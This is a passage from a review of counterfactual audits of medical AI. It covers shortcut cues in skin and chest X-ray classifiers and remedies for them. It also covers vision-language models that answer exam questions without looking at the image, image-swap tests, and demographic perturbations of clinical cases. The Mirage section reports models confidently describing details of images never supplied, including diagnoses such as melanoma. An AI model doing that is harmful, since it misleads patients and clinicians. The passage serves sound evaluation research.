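In an earlier version of the method, the discriminator compared a "malignant" edit with real photographs that the classifier had scored as malignant. This rewarded the generator for adding features common in those photographs, even if they did not affect the classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues removed this reward by having the discriminator compare edits with all real photographs.

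The generator made two versions of each original photograph, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. The researchers compared these versions with each other instead of with the original, so a flaw that the generator added to every image would not look like a cue that the classifier used.

Two dermatologists examined 960 pairs of images, made from 192 photographs for each of the five classifiers. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image the classifier had scored as malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences, at first in their own words and later also using a list built from those descriptions.

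| Cue | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant for all five, except one on a type of image it was not trained on | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | Used by three classifiers on magnified images | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Used most by the competition model | Yes |
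| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction varied between classifiers | Not in guidelines, but may indicate sun exposure |
| Skin grooves | More benign for two classifiers | Not an established sign |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually more benign on magnified images | Not an established sign |
| Pink tint across the image | Direction varied between classifiers | No, it probably reflects lighting or camera settings |

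Hair is a poor cue because melanoma can also occur on hairy skin. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that finding such mistakes would give developers a chance to correct them.

The number of pairs showing a cue does not measure how strongly the classifier depends on it, because dermatologists may miss a subtle change that has a large effect on the score. The researchers therefore tested one cue separately, using a formula to change the colour balance of 20,260 photographs. A pinker tint made DeepDerm, one of the academic classifiers, more likely to call a lesion benign, and made Scanoma, one of the apps, more likely to call it malignant. Both results matched the dermatologists' observations. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the other cues could not be tested this way because no reliable method could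 alter them one at a time.

The audit also found that darker skin around the lesion made the classifiers more likely to predict cancer in ordinary photographs. The effect was most prominent in the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. But the generator may not have separated skin tone from lighting, so the audit could not establish which one the classifiers responded to.

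### Chest X-rays with a shortcut of known strength

Auditors of an existing classifier don't know how much it relies on a cue, so they cannot easily check whether their image edits measure that reliance correctly. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, addressed this by building shortcuts of ten strengths into their training data.

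The shortcut was the direction of the X-ray. Patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from back to front, while those too ill to stand are often X-rayed from front to back. The researchers selected training images from the NIH dataset so that fluid around the lungs was increasingly concentrated in back-to-front views. When the shortcut was weakest, fluid was present in 18% of back-to-front images and 10% of front-to-back ones. When it was strongest, the figures were 81% and 0.6%.

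They trained classifiers at each setting, then used a generator to change the view in every test image while keeping the patient and the fluid the same. This changed the classifier's answer for 11% of images at the weakest setting and 47% at the strongest, and the share closely tracked the strength of the shortcut (rank correlation 0.94). A control edit, which flipped or slightly shifted the image or altered its colours, had about the same effect at every setting.

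The AUROC on real images ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 and tended to fall as the shortcut became stronger. A developer would have seen the lower score but not the reason for it. The fall suggests that the correlation was weaker in the test images than in the training images. At the strongest setting, a program that used only the view would have an AUROC of about 0.96 on images with the same pattern as the training data. In a test set with that pattern, the shortcut would therefore have raised the score and been harder to notice.

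One weakness of the control is that a flip or a small shift alters the image much less than changing the view, which reshapes the whole chest. A closer control would run each image through the generator without changing the view. Still, flaws in the generator are unlikely to explain the main result. The researchers used the same generator at every setting, so its flaws alone would not make the effect grow with the strength of the shortcut.

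### Training the shortcut away

The same kind of edited image can also go into the training data. If a classifier sees each patient in both views with the same label, the view no longer helps it predict the label. Xing and colleagues compared this with two simpler remedies at the strongest setting:

| Training method | Answers changed by editing the view | AUROC, real images | AUROC, edited images |
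|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59% | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Repeating images with rare combinations of view and fluid | 47% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary random edits, such as cropping and rotation | 66% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Adding images with the view changed | 12% | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Adding edited images greatly reduced reliance on the view but barely changed the AUROC on real images, so a developer who compared only AUROCs would have preferred to repeat rare images. The researchers used different versions of their generator for retraining and testing, so the classifier was less likely to have simply learned to ignore one generator's flaws. However, both versions used the same basic method and may have shared some flaws. The uncorrected classifiers changed 59% of their answers here and 47% in the earlier experiment at the same setting, so the exact figures are uncertain.

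Simpler remedies did better in another comparison. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs using data in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases. They tested rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis, and disentanglement, which separates the network's internal features for disease from those for sex. The last column shows how often a simple program identified a patient's sex from the features meant for disease. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

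| Training method | AUROC, standard test set | AUROC, pattern reversed | Sex identified from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Disentanglement | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

The uncorrected network scored 0.79 both on the standard test set and on one with no link between sex and fluid. Only reversing the pattern showed how badly it could fail. Disentanglement in the table uses one measure of how closely the two sets of features are related. Another measure, used on its own, worked about as well as the combination did.

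Rebalancing nearly matched the combination on AUROC but left more information about sex in the disease features. The rebalanced network may not have used this information, since a network can contain information that has no effect on its output. Editing the patient's apparent sex in the image would directly test whether the network relies on it.

Rebalancing may have helped less in Xing and colleagues' study because the study had so few rare cases to repeat. Their strongest setting included only 31 front-to-back images with fluid, few enough for a network to memorise. Müller and Berens drew their training images from a set of about 100,000.

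Delzer and Bender compared five remedies on artificial and real images, with similarly scarce data. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training data, was the most consistent. Bender helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The other four needed labels showing which images contained the false cue, and hospitals rarely have these. Developers also had too few rare cases to choose reliably between versions of a corrected network.

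### Edits that change too much

A change in the classifier's answer is evidence of a shortcut only if the disease stayed the same. Xing and colleagues checked this with separate classifiers that estimated view, sex, age and fluid. When their generator changed the view, the estimated view matched the intended one in 99.6% of images, but the fluid estimate matched the patient's original label in only 73%. When it changed the age, the fluid estimate matched in 83%. The checking classifiers also make mistakes on real images, so the generator did not necessarily alter the fluid in the other 27%. But the fluid estimate matched less often after changes to view than after changes to age, which suggests that changing the view sometimes disturbed the signs of fluid, or at least made them harder to recognise.

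The measured success rate of an edit also depends on which classifier checks it. When the researchers used the generator to try to add or remove fluid, the measured success rate ranged from 32% to 47% across six classifiers checking the same edited images. All six ranked the competing generators in the same or nearly the same order, so the comparison between generators is more reliable than any single success rate.

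Edits can also fail by producing images that do not look real. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that generated images of tissue may have unrealistic textures or cell nuclei with impossible shapes, and recommends expert review. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of counterfactual images of the eye, experts could not distinguish generated photographs of the retina from real ones, but they could identify generated cross-sectional scans of the retina more often than chance.

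A classifier may respond to details that people cannot see, so an edited image can look real to an expert and still be a poor test of what the classifier relies on. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes Alzheimer's disease classifiers that used patients' sex and race as shortcuts, although people could not recognise the visual cues in the brain scans. A generator could also leave a trace that people cannot see, and the classifier might respond to that trace instead of the intended edit.

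### Cues that an audit misses

The view experiment tested only the effect of the view, so a classifier that passed it could still rely on a hospital's marker or a chest drain. The dermatology audit searched more widely, but its dermatologists could report only differences they could see and describe. Its generators also learned from existing photographs, so the audit provides little information about rare objects such as skin patches. Reviewers with other expertise may help. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a Google framework in which an interdisciplinary panel interprets the cues in generated images.

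### When relying on a cue is reasonable

Some cues outside the diseased area contain real medical information. Brown spots can indicate a history of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma. A doctor would consider that history, and a classifier that uses the spots might be more accurate as a result. Editing the image can show that the classifier responds to the spots, but people have to decide whether it should use them.

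One consideration is whether the link will hold elsewhere. Sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma everywhere, whereas a marker's link with COVID-19 depended on how researchers had assembled a dataset. Another is whether the doctor already uses the same information. If a classifier raises its COVID-19 score for men because they were more often positive in the training data, a doctor who raises the estimate again because the patient is a man counts the same fact twice. DeGrave similarly notes that clinical information extracted from an X-ray may be redundant if the clinic already uses it.

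### Does a counterfactual have to be plausible?

Researchers disagree about whether an edited image must show something that could happen in a real patient. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* argues that counterfactuals must stay within the limits of human physiology to be safe and meaningful. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, criticises methods that look for the smallest change needed to alter a classifier's answer, because the resulting images are often implausible. A plausible image can show a doctor how a patient's scan would look without the disease.

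Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) reply in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that plausibility matters for modelling disease but is not required for auditing a classifier. If a small, medically meaningless change makes a classifier predict a tumour, that is a fault worth finding, and a generator trained to produce realistic images might never produce such a change. They also object that a generator is a black box too, so when the classifier's output changes, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the classifier or the generator is responsible.

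Their method edits images without a generator. It starts with an image that the classifier calls healthy and finds the most similar image that it calls diseased. It then identifies a small set of pixels in the diseased image that is enough for the classifier to call it diseased. The method gradually shifts a patch of the healthy image towards the values of those pixels, enlarging the patch if necessary, until the classifier's answer changes or the edit reaches a size limit. On brain scans and photographs of skin, the method changed the classifier's answers with smaller edits than generators needed. This comparison favours a method designed to keep edits small and does not show that the edits were more informative.

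The two sides partly answer different questions. An implausible edit can prove that a classifier has a weakness, but the weakness may never matter if no real image resembles the edit. A plausible edit is better evidence of how the classifier will perform on future patients, if it changes only what the auditor intended. A hospital about to replace its scanners therefore needs plausible edits to test how the classifier will handle the new images.

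Some plausible edits can be made without a generator. DeGrave and colleagues swapped real markers between X-rays, and their colour shifts resembled an ordinary difference between cameras. Anyone can inspect such simple edits, but they work only for cues that are easy to isolate. The dermatology audit used generated images to find the pink tint and a simple formula to confirm its effect, so the conclusion about the tint does not depend on the generator alone.

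## Changing what language models are given

Unlike an image classifier, which receives only an image, a language model that reads images also receives a question, often with a patient's history and a list of possible answers. Any of these can reveal the answer, so researchers who want to know what the model relies on have to change the text as well as the image.

### How a model can answer without looking

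Developers usually build these models by attaching an image reader to a language model that has already learned, from a vast amount of text, which diseases are common and how exam questions are typically written. If a question describes a tall, thin young smoker with sudden chest pain and breathlessness and asks what the X-ray shows, a medical student could guess "a collapsed lung" without seeing the X-ray, and so could the model. As with image classifiers, training rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it.

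The answer options can contain clues too. People who write exam questions often word the correct option more carefully, which makes it longer than the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, gave 13 configurations of open models questions from six medical image benchmarks, with parts of each question left out:

| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.6% |
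| Question and answer options | 54.0% |
| Answer options only | 29.7% |

Guessing would score roughly 20% on these questions. The researchers edited the answer options to find out which clues mattered. In 306 questions where the correct option was longer or more specific than the rest, they used GPT-5.4 to even out the wording without changing the correct answer, and accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. In another 101 questions, they removed giveaway words such as "always" and "never" from wrong options, and accuracy fell by 3.5 points. After the length edits, the models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unchanged wrong options 2.9 points less often. The models had probably been using length as a clue, although some rewritten options may also have become more medically plausible.

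Wang and colleagues then assembled 1,000 questions with fewer such clues. Without the image, the models answered only 5.2% of these correctly, far worse than guessing. The selection seems to have favoured questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, so a low score without the image does not prove that a model reads the image well when given it.

### Mirage: benchmark scores without images

Commercial models show the same pattern. *Mirage*, a Stanford study (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026), tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025, on three medical and three general benchmarks. It removed the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

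That percentage includes lucky guesses. The study's counts for MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with 2,000 five-option questions, make it possible to allow for them. In the last column, 20 percentage points come off both scores before the comparison:

| Model | With images | Without images | Share of accuracy kept | Share kept, above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
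| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

All three models scored well above chance without the images, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.9 points higher with them. That gain seems inconsistent with the study's statement that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them.

Asadi and colleagues took a much smaller language model, with three billion parameters and no ability to read images, and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, the model had practised on questions written in the same way as the test. The result shows that the wording of ReXVQA questions gives away many answers, so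 the comparison with radiologists doesn't measure skill at reading X-rays.

Models may also answer questions about a missing image without mentioning that it is missing. When the researchers asked 200 questions about images they had not supplied, the models confidently described nonexistent details more than 60% of the time on average. In another test, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. Its answers included heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis based on nothing. Ordinary chat interfaces flagged missing images more often than the programming interfaces that hospitals' software would use, but much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers stated that an image was attached.

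GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Benchmark designers often use that kind of instruction to find questions that can be answered without an image, so they may miss some of them.

Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without seeing the image. This removed 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and lowered GPT-5.1's score from 65.5% to 41.1%. But the rule also deletes good questions when a model guesses correctly. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³).

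### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A more direct test keeps the question but replaces the image with one that has a different correct answer. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays, such as "Is pneumonia present?" They tested eight systems with public weights: five models that read images and text, two language models that received only the question, and a simple classifier that received only the image.

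The researchers first recorded which questions each system answered correctly. For the questions that ask whether a finding is present, they then made two swaps:

- In the same-label swap, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's X-ray that had the same correct answer. The share of correct answers that stayed the same is the unrelated-image answer rate (UAR).
- In the opposite-label swap, they used another patient's X-ray with the opposite correct answer. The share of correct answers that changed is the opposite-label flip rate (OFR).

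A perfect reader would score 100% on both. A system that ignores the image would also have a UAR of 100%, but an OFR of zero. A system that changes its answer at random whenever the picture changes might have a high OFR, so the researchers subtract the changes that occur when the correct answer stays the same:

premium = OFR − (100 − UAR)

For MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model from Google, OFR was 53.5 and UAR was 76.1, so the premium is 53.5 − (100 − 76.1) = 53.5 − 23.9 = 29.6.

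| System | UAR | OFR | Premium | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |
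| Two text-only models | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignore the image |

(Some premiums differ slightly from the formula because a few systems did not answer every question under both swaps.)

LLaVA-Med received the X-rays but answered yes to every question. Mistral changed its answer about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so its changes did not follow the disease. The other systems used the image, but when the correct answer reversed, they kept roughly half of the answers they had originally gotten right. Each system showed the same pattern on X-rays from a second hospital.

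A model that gives the same answer after an X-ray is swapped may have ignored the new image or misread it. On the replacement images, MedGemma was right 76.1% of the time after one swap and 53.5% after the other, an average of 65%. A model that always used the image but read it poorly could have the same average, but it should do about equally well after both swaps unless it leans towards one answer. The gap suggests that the question, or a general tendency to say yes or no, also influenced MedGemma.

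A positive premium can also come from a shortcut, because the two patients differ in more than the finding. For example, a patient with fluid around the lungs may also have more tubes and wires. When the researchers counted only swaps in which both X-rays were taken from the same direction, the premiums of the four systems that used the image ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 across all swaps. Counterfactual images that differ only in the finding would be a cleaner test.

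The results also varied by disease. After the opposite-label swap, these four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). Three of the four changed less than 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung).

### Covering the evidence

To see where in the image a system's evidence lay, Lotfinia and colleagues used 452 questions for which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. They blacked out the box and counted how many correct answers changed. As controls, they blacked out an equal area in a corner of the image, and an equal area in a similar part of the body, usually the mirror-image position:

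| System | Finding covered | Corner covered | Similar area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Covering the finding had the largest effect on every system in the table. Covering a similar area is the fairer control, and compared with that, the effect of covering the finding was only four percentage points larger for Qwen.

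The image-only classifier changed the fewest answers, although it had the largest premium in the swap test. It may have used evidence outside the box, since some diseases affect both lungs or change the whole image. Two radiologists who took the same test on 100 of the cases also differed widely, changing 38% and 13% of their correct answers. A low rate of changed answers is therefore weak evidence that a system relies on the wrong part of the image.

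A system's confidence did not help identify which answers were based on the marked area. MedGemma's average confidence was 95.0% for correct answers that changed when that area was covered and 99.7% for correct answers that stayed the same.

### A text-only model and three radiologists

One of the text-only models, MedGemma-27B-text, was right on 55.3% of all the questions it answered. It beat LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%), which were both given the X-rays. But answering no to every question would have scored 52.0%.

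The text-only model's score reflects its tendency to answer yes, which it did on 92.6% of the questions about whether a finding was present. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, higher than Gemma-4-26B, but 46.4% on a further 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compared the systems using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for any system that always gives the same answer. On the questions that required the image, Gemma's balanced accuracy was 63.4% and the text-only model's was 53.0%.

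The comparison with radiologists also depended on how many of the X-rays showed the finding in question. Two radiologists read 200 X-rays, half of which showed it, and were right 86.0% and 82.0% of the time. The systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. Image resolution may explain part of this gap, because the radiologists saw each X-ray at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems at 224 by 224. A second set of 80 X-rays, chosen to include both easy and hard cases for AI systems, all showed the finding. Three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3% on this set, and LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering yes every time.

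### Why removing an image is a weaker test

Removing an image shows what a model does without one, which may differ from how it uses an image it has. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma's response to most of the questions was "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest." When Gemma, Qwen or MedGemma did answer a question about a finding, the answer was always no.

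With such a default, the score without real images depends on the test's mix of answers. A model that answers no whenever it lacks an X-ray will score 70% on a test where 70% of the correct answers are no, and will seem hardly to need the image. If only 30% are no, it will score 30% and seem to depend on the image heavily. Swapping in a different X-ray avoids this problem because the model still receives an X-ray, and the new one has its own correct answer.

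Refusals cause a similar difficulty. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blanks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 55.3%, largely because it refused to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost between 2.4 and 8.5 percentage points. GPT-4o's larger fall may show only that it was more likely to report that the image was missing, which is valuable but different from reading images well.

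Removing the image is still a good way to test a benchmark, since a question that models can answer without the image doesn't test image reading well. For example, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, built a benchmark of 286 questions with images from the exams that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists. They judged that 140 of these questions depended mainly on the image. Guessing would give a score of 20%.

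| Model | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 54.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning | 42.9% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.0% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 36.4% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest commercial model in the study, gained far more from the images than the open models did. Letting it reason before answering raised its score by 11 points without the images but by less than two points with them. The reasoning seems to have helped it work out answers from the text more than it helped with reading the images.

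### Training a model to respond to the image

Developers can also use swaps in training. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, first swapped images for similar-looking ones in tests of small open models. The swaps lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points on medical benchmarks, but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. They then trained a model with seven billion parameters using a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.5 if its answer changed when they swapped the image.

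The trained model answered 63.3% of 400 questions correctly, up from 56.5%. The share of questions it got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%. Scrambling the image left its answer unchanged in 70% of cases, up from 52%, although the training was meant to lower this figure. Some of the test benchmarks overlapped with the training data.

The method of choosing replacement images is another weakness. Zafar and colleagues required the two images to have different recorded answers, but these could be answers to different questions. The correct answer to the original question might therefore be the same for both images, and the reward would then encourage a mistake. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this by matching each replacement to the finding named in the question.

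### Changing who the patient is

The same kind of experiment works on text. Researchers write a case, change the patient's race, income or housing but not the symptoms or test results, and compare the model's advice across versions.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes one of the largest experiments, in which Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Some LGBTQIA+ groups received mental health recommendations six to seven times as often as other patients. The models also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The differences remained after correction for the number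 of comparisons.

Details about the patient or user also changed other models' answers. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Qwen suggested transfer more often for uninsured patients and gave lower estimates of women's need for pain medication. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) varied the user's background in questions about drug side effects. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small medical model, was less accurate for users with a postgraduate degree or private insurance than for those with less education or unstable housing.

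In the United States, doctors treat pain less often in patients from racial and ethnic minorities than in white patients, and a model trained on medical text might learn to do the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found almost no racial or sex bias in 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested in 24 configurations. The researchers used six acute pain cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians, and presented each case with patients of four races and both sexes.

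In some versions of their own cases, the researchers conveyed race and sex only through the patient's name, because models might give guarded answers when a case states the patient's race outright. They used two names for each group to avoid mistaking the effect of one unusual name for the effect of race.

None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main test remained significant after correction for multiple testing. For rated pain, every comparison ruled out a gap of one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise, and an earlier part of the study with four open models could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The few differences that remained significant after correction within a single model favoured Black patients.

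The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. A white man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the configuration.

These studies used different models, cases and decisions, so they don't necessarily conflict. A model could rate pain equally for everyone and still recommend more mental health assessments for homeless patients.

### How often an answer changes by itself

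Language models can give different answers to the same question. An experiment therefore needs to measure the noise floor, the share of answers that change when researchers repeat the same question. Suppose a model changes 20% of its decisions when the case describes a woman instead of a man. If it also changes 18% when researchers repeat the original case, the patient's sex may account for very little of the 20%.

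The noise floor, or how often decisions change when a model is run again on the same input, can be high. Young and Matthews describe a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which one clinical system changed 8.7% of its decisions on repeat runs. It changed 2.2% of decisions about moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% of decisions about caution with controlled drugs such as opioids. Across six models, the average rate of change ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

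In earlier work on emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Random variation could account for most of a figure near 10%, but it would be hard to explain one near 44% this way. In the pain study, they reduced this variation by comparing two patients only when the model had used the same random seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices.

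### Changing the wording

Young and Matthews also cite a triage study in which one stigmatising sentence about a patient, which added no symptoms, led models to recommend less aggressive treatment. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that the tone of the question can matter too. MedGemma 4B sometimes gave different answers to formal and casual versions of a question about the same X-ray.

Instructions to the model can have unintended effects too. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) added an instruction about diversity, equity and inclusion to medical exam questions. Across 47 models, the share of answers that introduced a demographic detail missing from the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. Averages ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording of the instruction. Adding nonsense text had no such effect. Most of the additions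 were harmless, but in 2.4% of responses the answer changed, nearly always from right to wrong.

Some apparent effects of wording come from changes in the format of the reply. When Lotfinia and colleagues shortened their question and dropped the instruction to answer in one word, LLaVA-Med, which had always answered "yes", mostly returned nothing. The few replies that the scoring program counted as "no" were sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number."

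### When a model should respond to a cue

A changed answer is a fault only if the detail should not have mattered. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, studied this problem in five small open models, including Qwen2.5-7B and MedGemma-4B. In their main experiment, they took eight facts from each of 500 cases and showed the models every combination of those facts, which made 256 versions of each case. For each version, they measured the margin, the model's score for a diagnosis minus its score for the closest rival.

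Testing combinations matters because two facts may have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the margin for pneumonia is 0 with neither fever nor cough, 1 with either alone, and 5 with both. The interaction between them is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, the part of the margin that their separate effects don't account for.

Five medically trained reviewers judged 130 of the strongest interactions without knowing which model had produced them. They considered 111 clinically valid, eight questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid interactions were among 20 that the automatic analysis had flagged for misusing an absent finding. For example, "no recent travel" made a model more confident of an asthma attack. Liao and colleagues had deliberately included many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an estimate of how often models misuse evidence.

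Medical judgement is needed to decide whether a model should respond to a change in skin symptoms. A rash is irrelevant to a groin hernia but is an important sign of lupus, an immune disease that affects many organs. In one lupus case, deleting the skin findings lowered the margin for the correct diagnosis by 7.5, as it should have. In a follow-up test, deleting or rewriting skin findings strongly changed the models' preferences in 29% of the hernia cases and 45% of the cases where skin findings were relevant. An audit that only counted changes would have rated the models worse on the cases where it made sense for them to use the skin findings.

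Models can also give too much weight to a relevant clue. Family history is a legitimate reason to suspect myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. But when Liao and colleagues deleted a mention of the disease in the patient's family, one model's margin fell by 9.5, and another model switched to a different diagnosis.

The way the researchers removed facts also affected the results. Deleting "no chest pain" from a case leaves the reader unsure whether the patient has chest pain, and the shortened case may read unnaturally. When the researchers wrote "not specified" instead of deleting a fact, the number of suspicious interactions per case fell from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral, so much of that model's apparent misuse of evidence was caused by the deletions. For Qwen, the number fell only from 2.38 to 2.17.

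Social details require the same judgement. A doctor might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because the patient has nowhere to recover, but homelessness would not justify a lower priority in the emergency department. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit that used patients' actual outcomes to decide which changes in priority were harmful. It found harmful changes when the researchers added homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history to a case, but not when they changed race, language or insurance.
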